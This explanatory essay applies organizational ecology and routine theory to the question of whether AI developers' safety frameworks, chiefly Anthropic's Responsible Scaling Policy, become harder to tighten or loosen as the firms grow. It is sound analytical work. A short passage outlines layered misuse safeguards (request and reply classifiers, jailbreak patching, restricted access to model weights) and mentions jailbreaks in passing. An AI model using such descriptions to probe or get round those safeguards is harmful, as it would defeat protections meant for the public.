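# Why safety commitments get harder to change as AI developers grow

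## Safety commitments, growing AI developers and organizational ecology

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will test, secure, restrict or hold back its models under stated conditions. Developers gather their commitments on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, in a document called a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. AI models change within months, and the people who write these frameworks expect to revise them. Both companies have grown from small founding groups to thousands of employees. Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies how whole populations of organizations form, change and fail, predicts that organizations become slower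 to change as they age and grow.

### What a safety framework contains

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve developers had one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve and identifies nine recurring parts.

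| Part | What the developer sets out | Frameworks that have it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need new protections | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on what users can get from a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will not release a model | 9 |
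| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | How testers draw out the most a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Who inside or outside the company checks compliance | 12 |
| Updating | How the framework itself may change | 12 |

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will put certain protections in place. A typical example in Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025 used a threshold called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

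Anthropic then tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices with a task. It also checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and compared the model's answers to biology questions with those of experts. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to apply safeguards it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The deployment safeguards protected against misuse by customers, and the security safeguards protected the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run.

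Each step leaves room for judgment. The term "significantly" has no numerical definition. Tests underestimate a model's capabilities if the testers prompt it badly, and only seven of the twelve frameworks address this problem. Developers also differ on when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release if a model has a "High" capability, and while the model is still in development if the capability is "Critical". All twelve developers reserve the right to update their frameworks, so changing a framework does not breach it.

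### Text, practice and systems

A safety commitment exists as a published text, a daily practice and a set of technical systems, and each can be hard to change for different reasons.

The text of a safety commitment is the easiest part to observe. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them with a marked-up copy showing the edits. The changes ranged from a single amended footnote in version 2.2 to a complete rewrite in version 3.0. Changing the text takes argument and drafting, sometimes a lot of both, but a developer can publish a new version without building anything first.

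What staff do day to day can depart from a written policy while the text stays the same. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its most recent round had finished three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look small, but someone reading only the published policy could not have known about them.

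The technical systems are the software and equipment that carry the commitment out. Anthropic's plan of October 2024 for its ASL-3 deployment safeguards had four layers:

- controls on who may use the model with which safeguards;
- classifiers, themselves AI models, that scan each request and each reply while the model is writing it;
- slower classifiers that examine the exchange afterwards;
- procedures for finding and patching jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around the other layers.

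The plan was to replace standing access to the model weights with temporary access. An employee would have to give a reason, confirm with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. To change such systems, a company has to write code, retrain classifiers and test the result against real traffic, and the engineers who can do this usually have other work waiting.

How quickly a developer revises its safety policy is weak evidence of how quickly it can change what it does. A new version may come out months before the safeguard it describes is working, and engineers can replace a filter overnight without changing the policy's wording.

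### Tightening and loosening

A revision tightens a commitment if it requires more of the developer, for example through a lower threshold, more frequent tests or more outside scrutiny, and loosens it if it requires less. Anthropic tightened its commitments in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company on behalf of its public mission, the power to approve the external reviewers of its risk reports. The footnote of May 2025 loosened a commitment by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier wording had excluded only insiders whom a state had compromised.

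Some revisions are hard to classify as loosening or tightening a commitment. After overdue evaluations in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. This loosened the schedule, but Anthropic's reason was that the shorter interval produced rushed, lower-quality tests. If that is right, the company may have learned more from fewer tests. A fair score would have to treat frequency and quality separately.

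To tighten a safety commitment, a developer normally has to change its practices and systems as well as the text, for example by running an extra test or building a stronger filter. Loosening a commitment can take effect as soon as the text changes, because staff only need to be allowed to stop. A company that had lost much of its ability to reorganize might therefore tighten slowly and loosen quickly, so the fact that developers have often weakened their published commitments does not by itself count against the prediction of inertia. However, staff may keep running a test after the policy stops requiring it, because the test has become part of how they work.

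### How the developers have grown

Small groups of founders started OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to two unnamed people cited by the *Financial Times* in a report relayed by Tetley (2026). Under that plan, OpenAI would add a net of roughly 85 people a week, and by the end of the year more than two in five employees would have been there for less than ten months.

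Anthropic, six years younger, is about the same size. It had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The number comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Revenue grew faster still, reaching $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the figure for the same months of 2025.

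Headcount may understate the size of an AI developer. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, worked six times as many hours as employees did. Whether agents make an organization harder to change is an open question. They might not, because sociologists link inertia to people, who have habits and careers to protect, and staff can rewrite an agent's instructions in an afternoon. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A new safety rule has to be applied to all of that work, and somebody has to check that the work complies.

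Age and size are more ambiguous for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft than for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the unit that trains the models is much younger and smaller than the firm that sells them. Microsoft dates from 1975, Google from 1998 and Meta, originally Facebook, from 2004. All three firms had tens of thousands of employees, established product lines and large legal departments years before anyone wrote a safety framework. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, when DeepMind was a four-year-old start-up. If the parent firm's age and size matter most, these developers should already be slower to change than OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't follow if the unit's age and size matter most.

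### Adaptation or replacement

In 1977, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman questioned the view, then dominant in the study of organizations, that organizations adapt when conditions change. Their paper, *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, offered selection as an alternative. They argued that most organizations stay much as their founders made them. When conditions change, those that no longer fit tend to fail, and new ones with different structures replace them. An industry can therefore change a great deal even if few of its firms do.

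George (2002), in an introduction to the field for Stanford's business school, points out that Pan Am, TWA and Eastern once dominated the American airline industry and that all three are gone. In steel, Bethlehem and U.S. Steel lost out to mini-mills such as Nucor. Hannan was motivated partly by the question of why so many organizations fail if they are so easy to reshape. Management books rarely address this question because they describe companies that transformed themselves and prospered, and leave out those that tried and failed. Organizational ecologists try to avoid this bias by counting the failures too. Hannan, his former student Glenn Carroll and their collaborators traced 3,845 attempts to start a car manufacturer in the United States, 11 percent of which reached production.

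Organizational ecology takes its models from population biology, though its researchers deny that they are using biological theory to explain companies. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, give as its principal tenet that organizations face strong inertial pressures once founded, and that populations of organizations change mainly through births and deaths. Hannan, in *Research*, a summary of his own work, limits the claim to "core features".

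An organization has structural inertia when it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. Suppose a developer needs six months to adapt its tests and safeguards to a new kind of risk. It is nimble if such risks appear every five years but inert if they appear every three months, even though it works equally fast in both cases. AI developers can therefore be quick compared with other industries and still inert relative to the changes in their own. A note that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggests that its models were catching up with its means of judging them. Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for the automation of AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

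Core features are those whose change forces many other changes, while peripheral features can change alone. In 1984, Hannan and Freeman limited the core features to four: an organization's mission, form of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. Researchers who tested the theory extended the list in many ways. One study of voluntary social service organizations, described by Singh and Lumsden, treated the sponsor as core and the chief executive as peripheral. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll conceded that the restriction to four features "now seems unfounded" and proposed judging a change by how much further change it sets off in the rest of the organization.

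By that criterion, different parts of a safety framework belong in different places. Clarifying the definition of a term may affect nothing outside the document, but a rule that no model ships until its filters pass a test affects what the company can sell, when it can sell it, and who has the authority to refuse a release.

Ecologists test whether changing a core feature is dangerous by using the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event such as failure happens to an organization that has not yet had it. If 200 firms are in business on January 1 and 10 of them fail during the year, the hazard of failure is about 5 percent a year; if 19 of the remaining 190 fail the following year, it rises to about 10 percent. Researchers can then check whether the hazard goes up after a firm reorganizes, compared with similar firms that did not. This requires data on hundreds of firms, preferably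 over decades. Twelve developers with safety frameworks, the oldest of which dates from 2023, are far too few, so here the theory provides mechanisms to look for, with evidence about them from other industries.

Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that organizations become more inert as they age and grow, as a by-product of the reliability that lets them survive. If the same is true of AI developers, growth may make it harder for them to tighten their safety practices, loosen them, or both. A developer that can no longer tighten its practices as fast as its models improve becomes more dangerous as it grows, but one that can no longer easily loosen them will keep promises it made when it was small, even after they have become expensive.

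## Why age and size are expected to slow change

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Hannan and Freeman gave their reasons for linking inertia to age and size. They tried to explain inertia as a result of selection, whereas in 1977 they had assumed it and worked out what followed for whole industries.

### From reliability to inertia

Hannan and Freeman's argument begins with two advantages a formal organization has over a loose group of equally talented people. An organization can be reliable, delivering what it promised on time and at the promised quality. It can also be accountable, documenting how it used its resources and which rules and decisions led to a result.

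*Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) illustrates reliability with Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger on its shuttle a seat. On June 12, 1961, Eastern flew an extra aircraft for one passenger who did not fit on the scheduled flight. The extra flight lost money, but the publicity more than made up for it. Accountability matters most where a product can do serious harm. Patients can insist on a licensed doctor who follows accepted procedures, though not on a cure, and a hospital must be able to prove that it provided such a doctor.

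AI developers face both demands. A company that builds software on a model needs the model to behave the same way next month. After an accident, courts and regulators will ask which tests the developer ran and who approved the release.

To meet such demands consistently, an organization has to reproduce its structure, keeping the same roles, approvals and procedures even when some of its people change. This is possible because people come to treat the organization's formal goals and arrangements as settled, which sociologists call institutionalization, and because they standardize their work into routines.

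Both of these also produce resistance to change. Employees defend the existing arrangements because they have built skills, status and careers on them. A company cannot easily remove this resistance without losing reliability, because both have the same source.

Selection completes the argument. Reorganizing disrupts reliable performance, at least for a while, and customers, investors and staff may leave before it recovers. If so, organizations that reorganize often will fail more often, and those still in business after some decades will mostly be ones that changed little. (Researchers have found this added danger in some industries and not in others.)

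The step from reliable results to a stable structure is a weak point in the argument. Customers care about what they receive, and an organization may have to change its procedures to keep delivering it when conditions change quickly. For example, a developer that ran its 2024 biology tests on a 2026 model would be reproducing its structure but might learn very little about the model.

### Separate reasons for age and for size

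Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to rise steadily with age because it takes time to formalize relationships and standardize work. A new company has few established procedures and few people with a stake in them. Singh and Lumsden describe further reasons, which Aldrich and Auster put forward in 1986. As an organization ages, its distribution of power becomes more fixed, its members grow more alike and so notice less of what happens outside, and its dealings with other organizations turn into ties that limit its freedom.

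Size should slow change independently of age. As an organization grows from forty people to four thousand, people can no longer coordinate just by talking to one another. They need written roles, reporting lines and control systems, and managers who depend on these come to value predictability. Each attempt at change also takes longer in a large organization with many linked units, which prolongs the disruption. Hannan and Freeman were less definite about size than about age. Larger organizations also have more money and spare people to put into a reform, which could make change easier.

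Age and size usually rise together, so a study that omits one may attribute its effect to the other. AI developers are unusual because they have grown large while still young. Anthropic, for example, would be expected to change as readily as a start-up based on its age, but as slowly as an established firm based on its size.

### How selection makes a population more inert

Selection can make a population of organizations more inert even if no single organization becomes harder to change. Suppose 100 companies start in the same year. Fifty reorganize readily and have a 20 percent chance of failing each year, while the other fifty rarely reorganize and have a 10 percent chance. After ten years, about 5 of the flexible companies and 17 of the inert ones remain, so the inert share has risen from half to roughly three quarters.

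In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved a general theorem that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, which no new organizations enter. Selection favors inertia more strongly when organizations have many parts that constrain one another and when people inside cannot see those connections clearly, and less strongly when organizations' cultures restrict which structures are acceptable.

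The theorem is of limited use for AI developers. It assumes that reorganizing is dangerous, and it depends on organizations failing, whereas the leading developers have grown and new ones keep entering the industry. It also describes populations of organizations, while whether Anthropic will be slower to change in 2028 than it was in 2024 depends on what happens inside a single surviving company. The theory needs another mechanism to explain that.

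### Familiarity and resistance inside one organization

Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2014), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, propose a mechanism based on what people get used to. They describe an organization as a list of features, each with a value. One feature might be "who approves a release", with the value "a committee of three". The distance between two such lists is the number of entries that differ, and an organization's speed is the distance it moves in one period. If a(t) is the list at time t and d is the distance, then:

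- actual speed: z(t) = d(a(t), a(t+1));
- potential speed: ψ(t) = the largest value of d(a(t), a′) over all lists a′ that the organization could reach in one period.

An organization has age-related inertia if ψ, its potential speed of change, falls as it gets older. Le Mens and colleagues use potential rather than actual speed in their definition, since a company may leave its arrangements alone simply because they work.

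People tend to like what they know, they get better at tasks they repeat, and they persuade themselves that the job they already have suits them. Le Mens and colleagues therefore assume that the longer an employee has lived with a feature, the more likely she is to take it for granted and to resist changing it, with anything from grumbling to active obstruction. Her exposure depends on either her time in the organization or the time since the feature took its present form, whichever is shorter, so it is brief for newcomers and for veterans whose rules have just changed.

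When an organization starts, its members have no tenure and its features have no age. Average tenure then rises, even if a constant share of the staff leaves each year. Longer exposure to a feature raises resistance to changing it, which slows change. The features that survive get older, and exposure to them grows further. Le Mens and colleagues prove that under these assumptions potential speed falls in every period if the organization always uses the same proportion of it.

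Staff turnover limits how far this process can go. If a share m of the staff is new in each period, the model's rule for tenure implies that average tenure levels off at (1 − m)/m periods. That is nine years if a tenth of the staff is new each year, and one year if half is. If OpenAI hired at the pace of its 2026 plan indefinitely, so that more than two in five employees were always in their first ten months, average tenure would never pass about fifteen months. The model assumes that newcomers replace existing staff, whereas OpenAI was adding to its staff, but newcomers lower average tenure in both cases.

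Rapid hiring should therefore hold off this kind of inertia, and Le Mens and colleagues accept that an organization with high turnover may never become too slow to keep up with its environment. However, their model gives every member equal weight. At a young company, early employees often hold the senior posts, and their attachment to the old ways may matter more than the open-mindedness of many new recruits.

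In the model, an organization that changes less than usual for one period has a lower potential speed in every later period than if it had kept up its pace, because its staff have had longer to get used to everything it left alone. Le Mens and colleagues suggest that an organization may want to keep altering minor features to preserve its capacity for change. But they also cite evidence that firms with a history of small refinements do particularly badly at core changes, so the practice may not help when a core change is needed.

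### American airlines before and after deregulation

Kelly and Amburgey tested the 1984 predictions on American airlines. From 1938 until October 24, 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled which airlines could enter or leave the industry and what they could charge. Of the 178 airlines licensed by 1985, 136 had usable data on size. Kelly and Amburgey followed these 136 from June 1962, or from their founding if later, until they failed or the study ended in June 1985.

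Kelly and Amburgey looked for changes in one core feature of airlines, their market strategy. An airline could add to the range of things it carried (passengers, mail, parcels and heavy freight) or cut back to one of them. It could also diversify by acquiring subsidiaries, or sell them off. For each of these four changes, they estimated the rate as r(t) = exp(BX), where X is a list of the airline's characteristics at time t and B is a list of weights. A characteristic with a positive weight goes with a higher rate of change, and one with a negative weight with a lower rate.

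The table gives the weights from the fuller model, which accounts for each airline's earlier changes. An asterisk marks weights statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Change in strategy | Number of changes | Deregulation | Age | Size | Earlier changes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting back to one product | 20 | −0.21 | −0.0003* | 0.15 | 2.89* |
| Adding products | 25 | −0.74 | −0.0000 | −0.41* | 4.59* |
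| Selling off subsidiaries | 10 | −3.15* | 0.0000 | 0.34 | 2.75* |
| Diversifying through subsidiaries | 34 | −2.10* | −0.0001* | 0.03 | 2.14* |

Older airlines were less likely to cut back to one product or to diversify. The weights for age look tiny, probably because the analysis counted age in days. If so, −0.0003 means a rate roughly 10 percent lower for each additional year. Age made no detectable difference to the other two changes. In a simpler model that left out the earlier changes, older airlines were less likely to alter their range of products in either direction, and age had no significant effect on what they did with subsidiaries.

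The results for size were weaker. Large airlines were less likely to add products, as Hannan and Freeman would expect, but the other three estimated effects of size were indistinguishable from zero. In the simpler model, the only significant effect of size was the opposite of what they would expect, with larger airlines more likely to diversify.

Kelly and Amburgey expected airline deregulation to bring more strategic change, but it brought less. In their simpler model, the rate fell for three of the four types of change, and in the fuller model it fell for both types involving subsidiaries. They count this as evidence against inertia theory. That is debatable, because inertia means lagging behind the environment, and airlines that kept their strategies while their industry's rules disappeared seem to have lagged.

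The airlines may also have changed in ways the study did not record. After 1978, they introduced hub-and-spoke networks, frequent-flyer programs and two-tier labor agreements. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that the new opportunities led companies to move money out of other businesses and back into flying.

Sixty-two of the airlines in the study failed or were absorbed by other companies. Large airlines failed less often than small ones. None of the four strategic changes significantly affected the chance of failure or absorption, and neither did mergers with similar airlines, which Kelly and Amburgey treated as peripheral changes. To explain this, they suggest that organizations may learn to handle change by repeating it. But the average airline made less than one change of each kind, and with so few cases only a large increase in risk would have been detectable.

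### Age in other industries

Two studies from Toronto seemed to contradict the airline result on age. Singh, Tucker and Meinhard (1988) followed 389 voluntary social service organizations from 1970 to 1982, and Baum (1990) followed 756 day care centers from 1971 to 1989. According to Kelly and Amburgey, older organizations changed their core features more often in both studies. Kelly and Amburgey also point out that both kinds of organization were fairly new, so even the oldest were not very old.

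The first of these results changed when the researchers took account of the time since an organization's last change. Singh and Lumsden report that before this adjustment, the rate of change rose with age for every feature. After it, the rate fell with age for core features, such as the sponsor, and rose for peripheral ones, such as the chief executive. Baum found a more complicated pattern in an earlier analysis of the day care centers, where strategic change peaked in a kind of adolescence, declined, peaked again when the centers were becoming obsolete, and declined once more.

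Singh and Lumsden describe several other studies, most of them favorable to the prediction. Older health maintenance organizations, which provide medical care for a fixed fee, took longer than younger ones to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status after a radical shift in their environment. American business periodicals changed less often as they aged. As semiconductor companies aged, the gap between their original and current strategies grew. This looks like an exception, but it is compatible with inertia, because a company that changes more and more slowly still gets further from its starting point.

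Le Mens and colleagues tested age more directly by measuring how far companies moved each year. They reanalyzed data on biotechnology firms from Sørensen and Stuart, who had found that older firms patented more often than younger ones, but that their patents stayed closer to the firms' own earlier work and influenced later discoveries less. Counting patents alone would have made the older firms look more adaptable.

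For the new analysis, Le Mens and colleagues recorded which of 2,458 technical subclasses each patent drew on, and counted two patents as far apart if they drew on different subclasses. They measured a firm's speed as the distance between its patent portfolios in consecutive years. Among 61 firms observed between 1987 and 1994, speed fell with age, steeply at first, and leveled off at around 20 years, an age very few of the firms had reached. The analysis compared each firm with itself over time, so fixed differences between old and young firms alone cannot explain the decline. The effect of age was about a third as large when they controlled for the calendar year instead.

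The measure probably exaggerates the decline because it averages over the whole portfolio and counts patents the firm already held as not having moved. Portfolios grow with age, and five new patents in an unfamiliar field shift a portfolio of ten much more than a portfolio of a hundred. Le Mens and colleagues controlled for the number of patents but assumed its effect was linear. They also caution that patents can be used to measure inertia only if firms always use the same share of their potential speed and if different patents require different internal structures. They consider both assumptions reasonable for biotechnology but did not test them.

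Together, these studies moderately support the claim that core features change less often as organizations age. The supporting evidence comes from several unrelated industries, and the most prominent contrary result weakened once the researchers accounted for time since the last change. Peripheral features may well change more often with age.

### Past changes and repetitive momentum

Earlier changes of the same kind were a better predictor of what an airline would do than its age or size. All four weights in the last column of the table are positive and significant, while earlier changes of other kinds mostly made a change less likely. The usual explanation for this pattern, called repetitive momentum, is that people become more competent and confident at a change they have made before. Kelly and Amburgey regard it as a complement to inertia, since an organization can change often while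 continuing in a direction it chose long ago.

Momentum may be a statistical illusion, though. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, imagine four firms, each with its own constant tendency to change. Firm A changes three times, B twice, C once and D never. A researcher who calculates the rate of change among firms with no earlier changes will average all four. Among firms with one earlier change, D is missing and the average is higher. Among those with two, only A and B remain, and the average is higher still. The rate seems to rise with every change, even though no firm has become more likely to change.

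Researchers can deal with this with a fixed-effects model, which compares each organization only with itself at different times. In *Momentum or deceleration?*, Beck, Bruederl and Woywode (2008) analyzed three data sets using both fixed effects and the methods of earlier studies. The earlier methods showed momentum, meaning that each change made another more likely, but fixed effects showed that each change made another less likely. They argue that a change usually improves something that was not working well, which then needs less changing.

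Comparing each firm only with itself may overcorrect for differences between firms. If a firm made three changes during a study, each one leaves fewer still to come, and the comparison can make this look like a slowdown. Earlier changes may have made airlines more likely to change again, or some airlines may have been more prone to change from the start.

The 2002 paper tracked changes to individual written rules, which resemble safety frameworks more closely than airline strategies do. It covered the personnel rules of a German bank and the quality management rules of an international manufacturer. If changes to such rules slow down as they accumulate, a framework that a developer has revised many times should be stabilizing. If change instead builds momentum, a developer that has loosened a commitment once is more likely to loosen it again.

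### Whether a safety framework is a core feature

Hannan and Freeman chose their four core features (mission, authority, technology and marketing strategy) because they help an organization attract resources. An organization's stated goals, for instance, justify its claim on other people's money and effort. Peripheral features protect this core from uncertainty or connect it to the outside world. Kelly and Amburgey give joint ventures and directors who sit on several companies' boards as examples.

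A safety framework could belong on either side of this line. OpenAI and Anthropic both present safety as part of their mission and recruit staff on that basis, so a framework spells out one of their stated goals. A rule about who may stop a release allocates authority, and a rule that withholds a model from some customers is part of marketing strategy. But much of a framework serves as a buffer by explaining the company to governments and critics, and a developer can rewrite those passages without changing what it makes or whom it sells to.

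If frameworks are core features, developers can be expected to make material changes rarely, to make fewer as they age, and to face some risk when they do. If frameworks are peripheral, revisions should be common and mostly harmless, and might even become more frequent with age, as changes of chief executive did in Toronto. Anthropic's frequent revisions suggest a peripheral feature, but they vary too much in importance for their number alone to settle the question.

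The 1984 list works better on single provisions than on a whole framework, as does the later test of how much further change a provision sets off. Under the list, the conditions for halting development and the rules about who decides are core, while reporting dates are peripheral. Test schedules are harder to classify because a longer interval between tests may be a minor convenience or may change how the company develops its models. Analysts should classify provisions before looking at the record of changes, because if they call a provision peripheral whenever the company changed it easily, they can never find the theory wrong.

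### Whether larger organizations change more slowly

The evidence that size slows change is much weaker than the evidence on age. In Toronto, voluntary organizations that started with larger boards changed their core features more often. Day care centers licensed for more children made more changes of one kind and fewer of another. Neither group included an organization the size of a large company, so these results provide little evidence about OpenAI or Google.

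*Organizational Size and Change* (Haveman, 1993) tested whether size slows or speeds change in savings and loan associations, American institutions that take deposits and lend mainly for housing. Haveman modeled how often they expanded into new markets after deregulation allowed it. Large associations should have expanded less if size mainly brings bureaucracy, and more if it mainly brings spare resources and market power.

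For three of the seven outcomes, larger associations were more likely to expand, though this effect sometimes weakened as size increased. For the other four, medium-sized associations changed the most. Haveman concluded that both processes operate at once but that market power outweighs bureaucracy.

The patent data do not show that size slows change either. Among the 61 biotechnology firms, the number of employees had no significant effect on speed. When Le Mens and colleagues extended the analysis to all 237 firms in the original sample, larger firms moved faster.

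Being larger therefore does not reliably make an organization slower to change. Haveman's curves are consistent with growth helping an organization to change up to some size and hindering it after that, but nobody knows what that size would be for an AI developer. The studies also measured mostly commercial moves, such as entering a market or developing a technology, where extra money and staff are a clear advantage and the organization hopes to profit. Tightening a safety commitment may bring in no revenue and may delay a product that other departments are waiting for. A large developer can more easily afford the engineers to build a new safeguard, but it may need many more people to agree before it can make the safeguard compulsory.

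## How a safety practice becomes a routine

The first time an AI developer holds a model back for a safety test, somebody has to design the test and persuade the people waiting for the model to accept the delay. By the tenth model, there is little left to argue about. A script starts the test, a named person reads the result, and the release schedule allows for the delay. The test has become a routine, a pattern of work that several people share and repeat without making a new decision each time. Hannan and Freeman traced both organizations' reliability and their inertia to such routines.

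### Memory and truces

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organizations turn their conclusions about past events into routines. A routine passes on the lesson of an event without its history. An engineer who joins a developer learns that a colleague has to approve her access to the model weights, but she may never hear about the argument that led to the rule. The rule can therefore outlast the people who made it, but she would find it hard to notice when the reason for it no longer applies.

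The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made routines central to their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). As Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2021) recount in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Nelson and Winter thought that organizations store knowledge in their repeated activities and "remember by doing". If so, organizations forget what they stop doing, and Levitt and March likewise report that they have trouble recovering old skills they have not used. A developer that tests whether each new model can help with biological weapons will remember how to run the test. But if nobody has ever applied its rule for halting a model's training, the staff would have to work out the procedure during the emergency.

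Organizations also lose routines when they hire many people quickly, because there is too little time to teach the newcomers. Rapid hiring may delay inertia, but it also threatens what the organization has learned. A developer that nearly doubles its staff in a year may find that it can easily change its safety practices but has trouble maintaining them.

Nelson and Winter also thought of routines as truces between people with different interests. Suppose a product team wants its filter to block fewer harmless requests, while a safety team wants it to let fewer dangerous ones through. After months of dispute, they settle on a threshold that fully satisfies neither team but lets both get on with their work. Anyone who later proposes a new threshold, even for a good technical reason, gives both teams a chance to reopen the dispute. Nelson and Winter believed that the fear of breaking a truce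 helps keep organizations from changing their routines.

*When Truces Collapse* (Zbaracki and Bergen, 2010) describes such a truce in how a company set its prices. The sales and marketing groups read the market differently, which did not matter as long as price adjustments were minor. A major price change brought their conflict over information and interests into the open. The study covers one routine, but it suggests that a developer could adjust a filter's threshold slightly with little trouble but face internal conflict if it replaced the filter.

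### The competency trap

Skill with an old method can also keep an organization from switching to a better one. In what Levitt and March call a competency trap, an organization does well enough with an inferior method that it keeps using it, and so never gets enough practice with a better one to make it worthwhile.

Suppose a team's familiar test finds 70 of every 100 dangerous behaviors in a model and cannot be improved. A new test could find 90, but the team would find only 50 with it at first, and 10 more with each quarter of practice.

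| Quarter after switching | Old test finds | New test finds | Running total, new minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | −30 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | −30 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | −20 |
| 5 | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| 6 | 70 | 90 | +20 |

If the team tries the new test for one quarter, it gets 50, compared with 70 from the old test, and goes back. If it keeps using the new test, it breaks even after five quarters and gains from then on. But if a better test comes along after a year and the team has to start learning again, it will have averaged 65 over that year, less than the 70 it would have averaged with the old test. In a fast-moving field, a team could have a sensible reason to put off every switch and still end up many generations of tests behind.

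According to Levitt and March, the trap is less likely when the new method is much better or when people learn it quickly. If the team gained 20 a quarter, it would break even after three quarters. The trap is more likely when an organization chooses quickly between methods, since it may drop the new one before anyone is good at it.

The trap is harder to escape in safety work. During the first two quarters, the new test misses dangerous behaviors that the old one would have found, and few managers want to defend a change that does this. The developer can run both tests side by side, but that roughly doubles the work. It also can't make a table like this one for its own tests, because it doesn't know how many dangerous behaviors it has missed.

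### When a threat frees money but hardens methods

*Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert's study of how newspapers responded to digital publishing, distinguishes two ways an organization can fail to change. Resource rigidity is a refusal to pay for something new. Routine rigidity is when the organization pays for it but keeps working as before.

Gilbert found that when managers saw digital publishing as a threat, they became more willing to invest in it but held more tightly to their existing ways of working. They kept decisions to themselves and allowed fewer experiments. A newspaper whose managers felt threatened might thus pay for a large website and then run it like the printed edition. Gilbert's remedy was a separate unit, whose staff could treat the new business as an opportunity. *Change in the presence of residual fit* (Gilbert, 2006), a later study of one newspaper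 company, found that the threat and opportunity views could coexist if the company kept them in different units.

A replication, *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change* (König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl, 2021), only partly confirmed this. It followed companies in book retailing and telecommunications, and looked separately at whether managers expected a gain or a loss and how much control they felt they had. According to ESCP's digest of the study, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, the prospect of a loss made companies more willing to invest only when managers felt a medium degree of control. The prospect of a gain could also have this effect, provided managers felt in control. The replication did support the use of separate units, which gave people the freedom to experiment.

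A larger safety budget after an incident is weak evidence that a developer has changed how it works, because the money may have paid for more of the tests it was already running. A separate safety team might invent better tests, but the engineers who run the main products eventually have to adopt the team's methods, and this strains the informal agreements that had settled earlier conflicts within the company.

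### Routines that change through use

Some researchers reject the idea that routines mainly make organizations rigid. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, distinguish the general idea people have of a routine (its ostensive aspect) from what particular people do on a particular day (its performative aspect). Each performance differs slightly from the others. People sometimes repeat a variation that worked well, and as others copy it, the general idea changes.

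Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines*, had already seen this in field research. One of her examples was a hiring routine that changed over time but was still recognizably the same routine. The way a developer reviews requests for exemptions from its safety filters could change similarly. Suppose a reviewer has trouble with one case and asks for a letter from the customer's university. The letter helps, so she asks the next customer for one too, and her colleagues start to do the same. The review has become stricter without a meeting or a change to the policy. It could become laxer in the same way if reviewers with a long queue stopped reading the letters.

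Much of the evidence for this view comes from close observation of a few workplaces, so it shows that routines can change through use but gives little indication of how often they do. The changes also tend to preserve the routine's purpose and general method. For example, the reviewer can improve how exemptions are handled, but she is unlikely to replace the filter. Such changes are consistent with inertia theory if they are peripheral, and continuing to improve an old method may even deepen a competency trap.

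### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, including the layered defenses against misuse for chemical and biological weapons that it had outlined the previous October. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

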